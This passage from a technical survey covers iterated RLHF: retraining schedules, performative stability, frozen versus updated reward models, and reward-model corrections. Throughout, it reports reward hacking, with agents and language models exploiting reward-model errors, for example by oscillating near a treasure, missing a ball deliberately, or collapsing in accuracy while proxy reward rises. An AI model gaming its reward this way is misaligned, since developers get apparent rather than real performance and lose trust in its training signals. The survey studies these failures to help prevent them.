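Their algorithm, A-PARL, adds the missing part of the gradient. It takes several policy-gradient steps, estimates how the best policy would shift if the reward parameters changed slightly, and uses that estimate in the next reward update. They prove that over $T$ reward updates the average squared gradient of the outer objective shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, so the algorithm approaches a point where small changes to the reward model no longer help. The proof doesn't cover ordinary retraining, and it assumes that rewards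 and policies change smoothly with their parameters, that each reward has a single best policy which training can't get stuck before reaching, and that the algorithm has exact gradients.

On three simulated robot tasks, with an automatic judge and five runs per method, A-PARL needed up to 63% fewer samples than PEBBLE to approach the performance of an agent trained on the true reward. In one example, the A-PARL agent opened a door after 500,000 steps, while the PEBBLE agent was still stuck. These results suggest that accounting for the policy's response can help in practice.

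Taken literally, however, the formula can favour a worse policy, because it rewards accurate prediction of comparisons and a worse policy's behaviour can be easier to compare. If a robot always walks equally well, no reward model can predict people's choices better than chance, and the loss is 0.693. If it falls over half the time, half of the pairs contrast a fall with a success. A good reward model predicts people's choices in those pairs almost perfectly, which lowers the average loss to about 0.35. The general framework of Chakraborty and colleagues lets a designer specify other goals, but their version for RLHF contains only this loss.

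### Does retraining settle down?

In the example of answer lengths, suppose developers restart the policy from the original 100-word version in every round. Training then changes the policy's average answer length by $k$ times the slope of the current reward model, and a heavier KL penalty makes $k$ smaller. At an average length of $x$ hundred words, new comparisons give a slope of $4 - 2x$. The table shows the average length in successive rounds. For the last row, we assume that pooling the comparisons from all rounds averages their slopes.

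| $k$ | Comparisons used | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Latest round | 100, 150, 125, 138, 131, settling at 133 |
| 0.5 | Latest round | 100, 200, 100, 200, 100, never settling |
| 0.6 | Latest round | 100, 220, 76, 249, 41, swinging ever wider |
| 0.6 | All rounds | 100, 220, 148, 153, 154, settling at 155 |

Once retraining stops changing the reward model, the model is performatively stable. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) explains that if developers optimise a policy against such a model and then retrain the model on the policy's outputs, they get the same model back. The concept of performative stability comes from *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, which studies models whose predictions change the data they later learn from.

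Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if

$$\epsilon < \frac{m}{L},$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how far the data shift when the model's parameters change, $m$ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and $L$ limits how quickly the loss's gradient can change. They also show that this limit is tight. In the example, each round multiplies the distance from the stable length by $-2k$, so retraining on the latest comparisons converges only if $k$ is below 0.5.

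Language-model training does not generally meet this condition. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* points out that a small change in the reward model can greatly change the policy that PPO finds. If two responses score 0.51 and 0.50 and refitting the reward model swaps the scores, a policy with no KL penalty switches entirely to the other response. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the best policy only goes from giving the first response 52.5% of the time to 47.5%. A KL penalty can therefore limit the sensitivity, but the theorem also requires a strongly convex loss (one that curves upward everywhere), and a neural network's loss is not strongly convex.

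Mandal and colleagues prove a similar result for reinforcement learning, in which the rewards and the workings of the environment can both depend on the policy. They add a penalty of weight $\lambda$ on the squares of the policy's visit frequencies, which measure how often it takes each action in each state. If only the rewards change, repeated retraining converges when

$$\lambda > \frac{24\,S^{3/2}\,\epsilon_r}{(1-\gamma)^4},$$

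where $S$ is the number of states and $\epsilon_r$ limits how much the rewards change as the visit frequencies change. For 100 states and a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty has to be 240 million times $\epsilon_r$. With twice that penalty, the theorem guarantees that 31 rounds bring the visit frequencies within 0.01 of the stable ones. Retraining may well settle with a far smaller penalty, but the theorem gives developers little help in choosing one.

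Later work has relaxed these conditions. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extends the result to large problems with a linear structure. When the learner has only a limited sample of trajectories, the extension needs an extra assumption that the sample covers enough of the relevant behaviour, and poor coverage is the difficulty with a learned reward. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) allows the environment to depend on its own past as well as on the current policy. A reward model trained on accumulated comparisons changes in this gradual way.

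Keeping old data can make retraining converge, as in the last row of the table. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that using data from earlier rounds makes retraining converge on a broader class of problems. But the model then responds more slowly to new evidence. In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that new ones would have enough weight when the agent's behaviour had shifted.

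The newest results don't require a limit on sensitivity, but their guarantee is weaker. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) considers a mixture of models, from which the developer deploys one at random. The mixture is stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data the mixture produces. Any algorithm that does nearly as well over time as the best fixed choice in hindsight leads to such a mixture. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar approach to reinforcement learning. It describes earlier work on prediction in which the remaining instability shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

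### A stable point can still be a bad one

In the table, the policy that settles at 133 words has a true quality of 3.56, compared with 4 at the ideal length. It falls short because the KL penalty pulls it towards the original 100 words.

Mandal and colleagues give an example in which a stable policy is suboptimal even without a penalty. A learner chooses action $a$ with probability $\theta$ and action $b$ otherwise. The rewards are $0.5 - \epsilon\theta$ for $a$ and $0.5 + \epsilon\theta$ for $b$. Always choosing $b$ is stable and earns 0.5 per step. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, choosing $a$ a quarter of the time makes the rewards 0.45 and 0.55, and the average rises to 0.525. But this policy is not stable, because retraining on those rewards would lead the learner to choose $b$ every time. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that earlier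 retraining methods for such problems all aim for stable policies, which can be suboptimal.

Would a policy do better if it took account of its effect on the reward model? Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, treat the process as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy leads, and the reward model follows by refitting itself to the policy's outputs. *PARL* has the opposite order, since its outer problem chooses the reward and the policy responds. Gauthier and colleagues show that a far-sighted policy would maximise

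$$\tilde r(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) + \big\langle \bar g,\ I(x,y) \big\rangle.$$

Here $I(x,y)$ is the change in the reward model's parameters if response $y$ became slightly more common in its training data, and $\bar g$ is the direction of parameter change that most increases the policy's average score. The added term therefore estimates how much the policy's average score would change after the refit. The term is typically negative for an overrated response, because training on judgements of that response lowers the reward model's scores for similar ones.

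This correction works especially well when developers fit the reward model to people's numerical scores by least squares, with an unpenalised constant term. The model's errors on the current policy's behaviour then average zero, so the policy's average predicted reward after each refit equals its average true reward. A policy that anticipated the refit would therefore in effect maximise true reward. This argument doesn't carry over directly to comparisons, because they don't determine the overall level of the scores.

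Standard training ignores the added term. Gauthier and colleagues argue that this can cause "alignment collapse", in which a policy exploits the reward model's errors and retraining on the resulting data reinforces them. Their analysis assumes that the reward model trains almost to convergence between policy updates and that its loss is strongly convex. With a linear reward model, they identify an equilibrium that is worse than the best available policy. In experiments with small networks, collapse was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward, a problem that new comparisons cannot fully correct.

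### Collecting every comparison at the start

The theory does not establish how much updating matters in practice. Christiano and colleagues ran an ablation, cited by Kaufmann and colleagues, in which agents did poorly when every comparison was collected at the start of training. An automatic judge answered all the comparisons. The robot experiments used 700 comparisons and five runs per condition. The Atari experiments used three runs and 5,500 comparisons, or 5,000 for the agents whose comparisons were all collected at the start.

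Under the usual schedule, a quarter of the robot comparisons and 500 of the Atari comparisons came from an untrained policy. On Atari, the rate of new comparisons had halved by the time the agent had seen 5 million frames.

Christiano and colleagues attribute the poor results to the agent encountering different situations as it learns. The early comparisons captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part led to bizarre behaviour. In Pong, where each player tries to hit a ball past the other's paddle, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. They played extremely long rallies, repeating the same sequence of shots.

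A likely reason is that an untrained agent loses nearly every point. The early clips would have shown many lost points and very few winning ones, so the reward model could learn that missing the ball was bad but had little evidence that scoring was good. Rating an endless rally above a lost point would have been correct. Later comparisons, from an agent that could return the ball, would have included more winning shots.

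An early mistake can also persist after the reward model that caused it has been updated. In the Atari experiments, the researchers trained the reward model for 200 passes over the first comparisons before reinforcement learning began, to reduce the chance of the agent irreversibly learning a bad policy from an untrained reward model.

The ablation shows that comparisons of an agent's early behaviour are not enough to train the reward model. It cannot show whether the reward model must keep being updated for every new agent, because a frozen model might work well if its training comparisons covered an earlier agent's progress from unskilled to skilled behaviour.

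### Training a new agent on a finished reward model

Ibarz and colleagues tested this on nine Atari games. For each game, they took the reward model from their most successful training run, in which 6,800 comparisons were collected as the original agent learned. They froze this model and used it to train a new agent from scratch for 50 million steps. This seemed to favour the new agent, which had a fully trained reward model from the first step and a reward that never changed.

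The new agents, trained with frozen reward models, did not do significantly better on any game than agents trained alongside their reward models, and they did much worse on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Plots of single runs on these three games show the predicted reward rising while the game score collapsed. The researchers had chosen the best reward model for each game, so the test, if anything, favoured the frozen models.

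In the game Private Eye, agents trained together with their reward models, with the help of human demonstrations, averaged 52,000 points. Agents trained on the game's actual score, with the same kind of help, averaged 42,500. Joint training therefore produced excellent policies on a game where a frozen reward model could badly mislead a new agent.

Ibarz and colleagues suggest that the timing of the learned rewards was partly to blame. The learned and true rewards generally agreed better when added up over 1,000 steps than over 25. If a reward model gives the points for collecting a treasure slightly too early, as the character approaches it, the total over a normal game is still right. But an agent could keep stepping towards the treasure and back, earning the learned reward repeatedly without ever scoring.

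When comparisons continued during training, a judge could mark such behaviour as bad once it became common. Ibarz and colleagues still saw the score drop temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes, but reward hacking persisted only with frozen reward models. Their schedule added few new comparisons, which works out to about 53 in the first 100,000 steps and about 5 in the last 100,000.

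The automatic judge labelled new clips immediately after each block of 100,000 steps. In the experiments with human judges, labels arrived about every six hours, or every 12 blocks, so an agent could exploit an error for over a million steps before anyone corrected it.

Updating also cannot remove errors that the judges keep making. In Pong and Breakout, the people judging clips prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points. The resulting reward models sometimes made it worthwhile for the agent to miss the ball deliberately and get an easy hit after the restart. More comparisons from the same people would have confirmed this reward, since it matched their choices.

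### How more training can produce a less reusable reward model

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, investigated why frozen reward models fail with new agents. They first train the original agent (the sampler), whose behaviour supplies the clips. They then freeze the reward model, train a new, randomly initialised agent (the relearner) on it and measure the relearner's true return.

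Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for running fast with little effort. Every sampler's reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons, collected in 50 batches of 40. The researchers varied only the sampler's total training, from 1 million to 8 million steps, or 20,000 to 160,000 steps per batch. They ran each setting ten times and trained five relearners on every resulting reward model, giving 50 relearners per setting. Samplers and relearners both used soft actor-critic, and the samplers relabelled their stored experience whenever the reward model changed.

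More training between batches raised the samplers' true return but lowered that of the relearners. Ranking the reward models by the samplers' performance would therefore have put the settings in the wrong order.

The researchers examined the comparisons from example runs to find out why. A sampler with 8 million steps became skilled early, so most of its clips showed good running. A sampler with 1 million steps produced clips across a wider range of quality. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a reward model learned from a highly trained sampler's clips overfits to skilled behaviour and gives poor guidance to a new agent. This is plausible, but they did not test it. One test would be to add comparisons of clumsy running to the data from a highly trained sampler.

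Their explanation is the reverse of what probably happened in Pong, where the reward model had been trained on too little good play. A reward model that can train a new agent seems to need comparisons of behaviour at every level from incompetent to skilled. Collecting comparisons mainly from the current policy's behaviour may serve that policy well but leave the reward model with too few examples of earlier, less skilled behaviour.

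The effect did not appear in a 10-by-10 grid where the agent had to reach one corner. Training the sampler for longer left the relearners' performance largely unchanged, even though the learned reward's directly measured distance from the true reward grew after 400,000 steps. McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a small world the sampler either finds the best policy or explores too little to learn anything, so gradual decline is unlikely.

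In another grid task, they tested whether the design of the reward model matters by comparing a single reward network with an ensemble of five whose outputs they averaged, using 20 random seeds. The grid was 20 by 20 cells and had two rooms joined by a narrow gap, with reward for staying in the inner room. The samplers did about equally well with either design. Every relearner trained with the ensemble did at least as well as its sampler. With single networks, some relearners did substantially better than their samplers, but almost as many did substantially worse, earning almost nothing.

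The samplers rarely visited the outer room, so few comparisons covered it and the networks' scores there were almost arbitrary. If a network's errors on 200 unfamiliar cells are independent and normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 5, the highest false reward averages about 13.7. This exceeds the best true reward of 10, so the optimal policy under the learned reward leads to that cell. Averaging five independent networks divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{5}$, lowering the highest false reward to about 6.1. Real networks trained on overlapping data make similar errors, so the benefit would be smaller.

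This grid test was unusually strict because the researchers calculated the relearner's policy directly from the reward model instead of having it learn by trial and error. The relearner could therefore find a false reward anywhere in the grid, including places an ordinary agent might never reach.

McKinney and colleagues are cautious about generalising because their judges were simulated and their tasks were simple. In HalfCheetah, for example, the true reward is close to a linear function of the robot's measurements. They do not know whether the failures in Atari have the same cause, or whether ensembles and shorter sampler training would help on larger problems. The simulated judges also followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so they made random mistakes but had none of people's consistent biases. In their 2026 experiments, Gauthier and colleagues studied these feedback loops in a language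 model with 1 billion parameters, but they tested continued retraining, not relearning from a frozen reward model.

### A good policy does not prove that the reward model is good

A policy trained alongside its reward model can perform well even if no single version of the model would have trained it well from start to finish. Each version only had to move the policy in roughly the right direction at that stage of training, and later comparisons could correct mistakes. A new agent trained on the last version gets no such corrections, and may pass through situations where that version was never accurate.

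This may not matter to a developer who wants only the policy, since they can throw the reward model away. McKinney and colleagues argue that such a procedure is better described as learning a policy from preferences than as learning a reward function. The quality of the reward model does matter if developers plan to use it with a larger network or a different learning algorithm, or to publish it for others.

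Relearning tests this directly, but a failure can come from the reward model or the learning algorithm. The reward model is clearly at fault if the relearner's predicted reward is high while its true reward is low, as in the three Atari games. Otherwise, the learning algorithm may have failed. It also makes sense to train several relearners on each reward model, because results varied so much between seeds in the two-room grid.

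A policy that performs well does not prove that its reward model is correct either. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a reward network on a grid task in which an agent earned 1 for reaching a goal block. The network had learned to give a reward whenever no goal was visible, because the agent covers the block when it reaches it. When the researchers removed the goal by hand, the network gave a reward of nearly 1 even though the agent had not reached the goal. In a version with two goals, the network's output was close to 0 when the agent reached one of them and slightly negative otherwise. In both versions, policies trained on the learned reward still did almost exactly as well as policies trained on the true reward.

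The network had learned from true reward values, but the same thing could happen with a reward model trained on comparisons. The network would have passed a relearning test on either grid. Michaud and colleagues point out that it would fail completely if the grid contained an object that destroyed the goals, because the agent would learn to seek out that object. A relearning test therefore gives evidence about a reward model only in the environments where developers run it.

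Some training procedures include a mild form of this test. In the playhouse tower experiment, for example, the restarts meant that each reward model had to guide an agent that had not trained alongside it. This was easier than starting from random behaviour because, after imitation training, those agents could already follow many instructions. But when a policy continues training from one round to the next, its success can hide gaps in the reward model that a restarted policy would encounter.

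## Does repeated retraining solve the problem for language models?

Repeated retraining reduces overoptimisation in language models but has not eliminated it in experiments so far. How much it helps depends on what developers carry over from one round to the next. It is usually worth keeping old comparisons and often better to discard a policy that has already exploited a reward model.

### From continuous labelling to regular rounds

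Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI tried continuous updating on a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). In some runs, people judged the policy's latest outputs throughout training, and in others they judged only outputs of the original model. Fresh judgements were important for summarisation but not for simpler tasks, such as continuing a story in a positive tone.

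Collecting labels continuously meant running labelling, reward-model training and policy training at the same time, which made it hard to check the quality of the labels. Ziegler and colleagues suggested working in batches instead, freezing the reward model during each round of policy training. Fresh labels also did not correct for the labellers' own habits. The summarisation policies mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and the researchers suspected that this exploited simple rules of thumb that labellers relied on.

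In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic updated their reward models and policies about once a week. The reward models were poorly calibrated at high scores, so their predicted preferences matched people's choices less closely when both responses scored well. The researchers attributed this to a shortage of comparisons between good responses, which each improved policy could then supply. They also compared training sets of equal size and found that people preferred the policy whose reward model had learned partly from newer outputs. Unlike in the playhouse tower experiment, the amount of data could not explain this result.

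Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive versions of a chat model. Its developers warned that a reward model quickly loses accuracy if it isn't trained on the new policy's outputs, so they collected comparisons on the latest version before training the next. They trained one version only on the previous version's best responses, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems, so they trained later versions on the best responses from all earlier rounds.

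### Four rounds with a fixed judge

These teams changed several things at once, so their results do not show which parts of the cycle matter. Lorenz Wolf, Robert Kirk and Mirco Musolesi tested the parts separately in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human judges. Each round had four steps.

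1. The latest policy writes two responses to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The gold model picks the better response in each pair.
3. A new proxy reward model, with 70 million or 160 million parameters, learns from these choices. It always starts from the same pretrained network.
4. PPO trains a policy on the frozen reward model for 6,000 steps.

The researchers ran four rounds, using eight random seeds for each combination of choices except one, which had four. They measured gold scores on 2,000 new instructions every 300 steps of policy training. The KL penalty was very light, which left plenty of room for overoptimisation. With a coefficient of 0.0001, moving 200 nats from the reference model reduced the reward by only 0.02. In the first round, gold scores collapsed beyond about 200 nats and became negative.

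The researchers trained the reward model on comparisons from the latest round only, from all rounds pooled, or from an equal sample of each round totalling 1,000. To isolate the effect of this choice, they restarted the policy from the supervised model every round and used only the newest reward model. By the fourth round, all three options kept the gold score positive even at high divergence. Pooling did best, especially between 50 and 200 nats of divergence.

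The latest-round-only option best isolates the effect of updating. Its fourth reward model was trained on as many comparisons as its first, and the policy started from the same place, so the improvement must come from which policy's outputs the gold model labelled. This combination was run with only four seeds, but its result agrees with the equal-sized comparison by Bai and colleagues.

The extra benefit of pooling seems to come mainly from having more data. Sampling equally from all rounds gave the reward model the same variety as pooling but only a quarter of the data by round four, and it did only slightly better than using the latest round alone. Quantity may have mattered more than usual here because Wolf and colleagues began with only 1,000 comparisons. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than guessing. If the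 same threshold applied to Wolf and colleagues' models, part of the improvement over the first round came from no longer being severely short of data.

Averaging the scores of all the reward models so far, or averaging their weights into a single network, did about as well as using the newest model, but not as well as pooling the data. With proxy reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores improved substantially, as did the more cautious rule of taking the lowest score from any model. Both approached the results of pooling by the fourth round. However, they require running every past reward model during policy training, while pooling adds computation only when training the reward model.

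**Which policy to start from.** The researchers compared restarting from the supervised model with continuing from the last policy, and with a compromise that interpolates between the two most recent starting and finishing points:

$$\pi_k^{\text{init}} = (1-\eta)\,\pi_{k-1}^{\text{init}} + \eta\,\pi_{k-1}.$$

The formula applies to the network's weights. At $\eta = 1$ the new round simply continues from the last policy.

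Restarting was the most robust option. Policies that continued without a restart overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. Restarted policies improved every round under the same rule for choosing comparisons. Interpolated policies improved steadily on average, but the runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover. Interpolation worked better with the larger reward model, which probably damaged the policies less in the early rounds.

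Most methods improved little after the third round. Some slowing is expected when data is pooled across rounds, because 1,000 new comparisons double the dataset in round two but enlarge it by only a third in round four. A small gap between proxy and gold scores remained after four rounds with every method tested.

Wolf and colleagues also compared the distributions of proxy and gold scores, after standardising both, and found that they became less similar again at high divergence in every round. This comparison can reveal differences among the highest scores that an average would hide, but it ignores which response received which score. If one model gives three responses 1, 0 and −1 and another gives them −1, 0 and 1, the distributions are identical although the rankings are reversed. The gold scores are therefore better evidence that the reward models improved.

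These experiments used very small models by current standards. The researchers justify the small policy by citing Gao and colleagues, who compared only two policy sizes. The smaller proxy had a hundredth as many parameters as the gold model, so some of the remaining gap may reflect limits on what a network that small can represent.

The judge was also unrealistically consistent. The same gold model labelled every round and marked the final results, so its flaws could never show up as errors. Human judges disagree, get tired and may find a later policy's responses harder to assess, so more rounds of human labelling would add different mistakes as well as more information.

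### Why restarting helps

Restarting the policy from the supervised model removes most of the harm of a changed target, because nothing in the new policy depends on the old reward model. The policy regains the supervised model's variety, and the critic has no outdated estimates if it restarts too. However, as in the playhouse tower experiment, the developer must repeat the policy training in each round.

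Continuing from the last policy has two drawbacks. One is the loss of exploration described earlier, which Wolf and colleagues blame for the failure of their continued policies. The other comes from the KL penalty. If developers also make the last policy the new reference model, and each round reaches its best policy, the formula for the best policy can be applied repeatedly. After $m$ rounds it gives

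$$\pi_m(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{0}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_1(x,y) + r_2(x,y) + \dots + r_m(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $r_k$ is the reward model of round $k$. The final policy therefore optimises the sum of all the reward models, including those that later data showed to be wrong.

Suppose the original model gives responses A and B equally often, and $\beta = 1$. The first reward model overrates A, scoring A 2 and B 0. A corrected reward model scores A 0 and B 1. A policy restarted from the original model and trained on the corrected reward model gives B 73% of the time. A policy that continues training, with its predecessor as the reference, accumulates rewards of 2 for A and 1 for B, so it gives B only 27% of the time. A second round on the corrected reward model raises this to 50%, and a third raises it to 73%.

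Keeping the original model as the reference avoids this sum, although a policy carried over from earlier rounds can still be slow to explore. In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, the penalty was probably too weak for the reference to matter much, so lost variety is the more likely cause.

Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. In iterative DPO, each round's policy usually becomes the reference policy in the next round's training loss. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out that the objective therefore changes every round, and that a policy misled by noisy preferences biases the next objective. These errors can grow over the rounds and make performance oscillate.

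### How a policy responds to an edited reward model

Restarting after every correction is expensive, so developers have a reason to change the reward model and continue training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tested how partly trained language models respond to such changes. They took six policies with 1.7 billion parameters, each already trained for 600 steps, and trained each for another 200 steps on nine reward models separately, giving 54 runs. Eight of the reward models had altered preferences for features such as headings, lists and closing summaries, and the ninth was a retrained copy meant to preserve the original preferences.

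Before training, they predicted the change in each feature's average amount $s$ from the formula

$$\Delta s \approx \kappa\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_x(f,\ \Delta r)\big].$$

Here $f$ is the amount of the feature in a response, $\Delta r$ is the response's new score minus its old one, and $\kappa$ is a constant fitted to the results. The covariance is taken over responses to the same prompt. Suppose four responses contain 0, 2, 4 and 6 headings, and the edit changes their scores by +0.3, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. The covariance is −0.5, so we expect the policy to use fewer headings.

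The forecasts worked well. In two of the eight edits, which made summaries more valuable and headings less so, responses grew so long that 48% and 30% of them hit the length limit. The researchers excluded these two edits from the main analysis, following a rule they had set in advance. For the other six edits, 20 of the forecast changes had the same direction for all six policies, and the policies always moved in that direction. The formula explained 82% of the size of the changes after 200 steps. On three real improvements to a reward model, it explained 66%, using a constant carried over from the earlier runs.

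A language model can therefore adapt to a changed reward. By steps 20 to 30, 18 of the 20 changes were already in the predicted direction. These policies may have adapted because they were much less damaged than the ones Wolf and colleagues failed to rescue. The KL coefficient had no effect on the initial response, so a heavier penalty limits how far a policy eventually moves after a reward edit but not how quickly it starts to move.

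Predicting whether an edit would help was harder. Wang and colleagues used the same formula to forecast the gap between the proxy score and a gold score. Over the first 30 steps, the predicted and actual rankings of the edits had a correlation of 0.94. By step 200, the ranking of the artificial edits had reversed, although the real improvements kept their order. A short trial can therefore mislead developers about which correction will work best. The runaway lengths also show that correcting one exploitable feature can expose another.

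### Correcting the reward model without new labels

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to adapt the reward model to a new policy using only the old comparisons. They give more weight to pairs of responses that the current policy would be likely to write. The basic weight for responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ is

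$$w = \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_0(y_2 \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi_0$ is the model that wrote the pair. If the policy has become three times as likely to write one response and twice as likely to write the other, the pair counts six times as much. With unlimited data, this produces the best reward model of its kind for the current policy's outputs.

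Reweighting helps only where the old data contain some relevant evidence. In the earlier answer-length example, people compared answers of 80 to 120 words, and a linear reward model learned a slope of 2. Giving more weight to the longest answers would lower the slope towards 1.6. But the true slope at 400 words is −4, and no reweighting of these answers can reveal that.

Each time Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model, they then continue from the current policy, make it the new KL reference, and reset the critic and the optimiser. The table gives the percentage of responses that a gold reward model rated above reference responses.

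| Task and policy | Standard training | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

The first row averages three seeds, and the others come from single runs. The gains on summaries are large, and they also appeared when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as labeller and judge. In that test the win rate was 70.4%, compared with 57.0% for standard training. The method increased training time by about a fifth. Gains again levelled off in a longer test, where the win rate rose from 71.7% after three stages to 74.4% after four and 74.9% after five.

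The evidence that reweighting the comparisons produced these gains is weaker. In an ablation with one seed, standard PPO scored 59.6% and the full method 71.7%. Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model raised the score to 67.5%, which accounts for 7.9 of the full method's 12.1-point gain. Resetting the critic and optimiser alone added 0.4 points.

The weights themselves were also nearly uniform. Raw weights vary wildly for long responses, so the researchers flattened them, replacing $w$ with

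$$\left(\frac{w}{0.9 + 0.1\,w}\right)^{0.001}.$$

A pair that has become a million times less likely under the current policy keeps 98.6% of its weight, and no pair can have a weight above 1.003. Stronger weighting produced no consistent improvement. The remaining 4.2 points might come from these small differences in weight, from replacing one imperfect reward model with another with different errors, or from chance. Retraining the reward model with equal weights would help distinguish the first two explanations, but the ablation does not include this.

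### How often to update

In the same study, Ackermann and colleagues normally retrained the reward model after every 100,000 samples of policy training. Retraining more often gave worse final results and a lower gold score for the same KL divergence. They suspect the critic was the cause, because its errors were high for roughly the first 20,000 samples after each reset. That is about a fifth of each stage on their usual schedule, but it would be about four fifths if they retrained every 25,000 samples.

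This result seems to conflict with *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which updates the reward model at every step of policy training. The policies solve mathematics problems, and the reward model receives the reference answer alongside each attempt. After each policy update, *Cooper* picks an attempt that a rule-based checker has marked correct. An assistant model rewrites that attempt to reach a wrong answer, and the reward model learns to score the original above the rewrite.

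The checker suits this purpose because it rarely accepts a wrong answer. In a test, 345 of the 360 answers it accepted were correct, a precision of 96%. But it accepted only 345 of the 549 correct answers, often because it could not parse an unusual format. The reward model can still give credit for correct answers that the checker misses.

The table shows average accuracy over five mathematics tests, calculated from the individual scores.

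| Policy | Before training | Rule-based checker as reward | Frozen reward model | Updated reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 54.6 | 57.5 | 29.2 | 58.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.5 | 42.2 | 24.8 | 42.7 |

(The paper prints an average of 38.9 for the frozen model with Qwen, but the five scores it lists average 29.2.)

Training on the frozen reward model left both policies much worse than before. With Qwen, rewards rose to nearly 1 at about step 120, just as the policy's test accuracy collapsed. When the reward model was updated during training, rewards stayed near 0.5 and the policy's accuracy kept improving. The updated reward model's own accuracy on a fixed test stayed within half a point of 89.7%. Since updating still prevented the collapse, that test evidently missed the errors that caused it.

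Such frequent updates may have worked here partly because the policies were trained with GRPO, which has no critic to retrain and is unaffected by shifts in the overall level of the scores. Each update also adjusted the existing reward model slightly instead of fitting a new one. This suggests that how much an update disrupts training depends on how much it changes the scores and how much of the learner has to be rebuilt afterwards. Neither study varied these factors separately, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

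The advantage over using the checker directly was only about half a point for each policy. Hong and colleagues show that a trustworthy outside signal can keep a reward model safe to train on, but developers usually use learned reward models because they lack such a signal. For open-ended writing, the corrections would have to come from people or from another model that could be wrong.

### Using the change in scores as a warning

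Gauthier and colleagues get some information about errors from the updates themselves. If a response's score fell at the last update, the reward model had probably overrated it, and may still be overrating it. In its simplest form, their method adds a multiple of the latest change to each score:

$$r_t(x,y) + \gamma\,\big(r_t(x,y) - r_{t-1}(x,y)\big).$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction and is not a discount factor. With $\gamma = 1$, a response whose score has fallen from 3.0 to 2.4 receives 1.8, so it now ranks below a response that has stayed at 2.0 and still receives 2.0. The formula extrapolates from the reward model's last change, so it works only if that change was in the right direction. If noise caused the change, the formula would amplify the noise.

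The researchers tested a more elaborate version for comparisons on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters over 500 updates. At each step, the policy wrote eight responses and learned from the one with the highest adjusted score. A separate model then compared the trained policies on 817 questions. The adjusted policy showed a small benefit over ordinary iterated training, winning 242 comparisons, losing 201 and tying 374. Another version won 440 and lost 256, but the first result is a fairer measure of the idea because the second version consulted the simulated judge when choosing responses, which ordinary training could not do.

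### Which outputs deserve a judgement?

Judging samples of what the current policy writes, as is usually advised, can miss rare problems. If the policy invents a source in one response in 1,000, a sample of 500 responses has a 61% chance of containing no example. If the reward model overrates invented sources, training could then make them common before any judge has seen one.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) addresses this by having experts label outputs that a policy might come to favour later. Its method, envelope sampling, assumes that the true reward lies within a certain distance of an automated judge's score, and selects outputs to limit the worst loss that this could allow. The developer uses the experts' labels to correct the judge before policy training starts. On clinical notes and a test of sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), this reduced reward hacking,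 whereas corrections based on the original model's ordinary outputs did not. The method depends on guessing correctly how wrong the judge could be.

Developers can also use a small number of good judgements during training. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) tests random audits, in which a stronger judge checks some responses and the policy loses reward for faults. A consistently faulty policy loses the same reward on average whether 10% of responses are checked with a penalty of 1 or 1% are checked with a penalty of 10. In the experiments, frequent mild audits improved quality, while rare severe ones had hardly any effect. This is probably because the policy learns from batches of samples, and most batches would contain no penalties when audits are rare.

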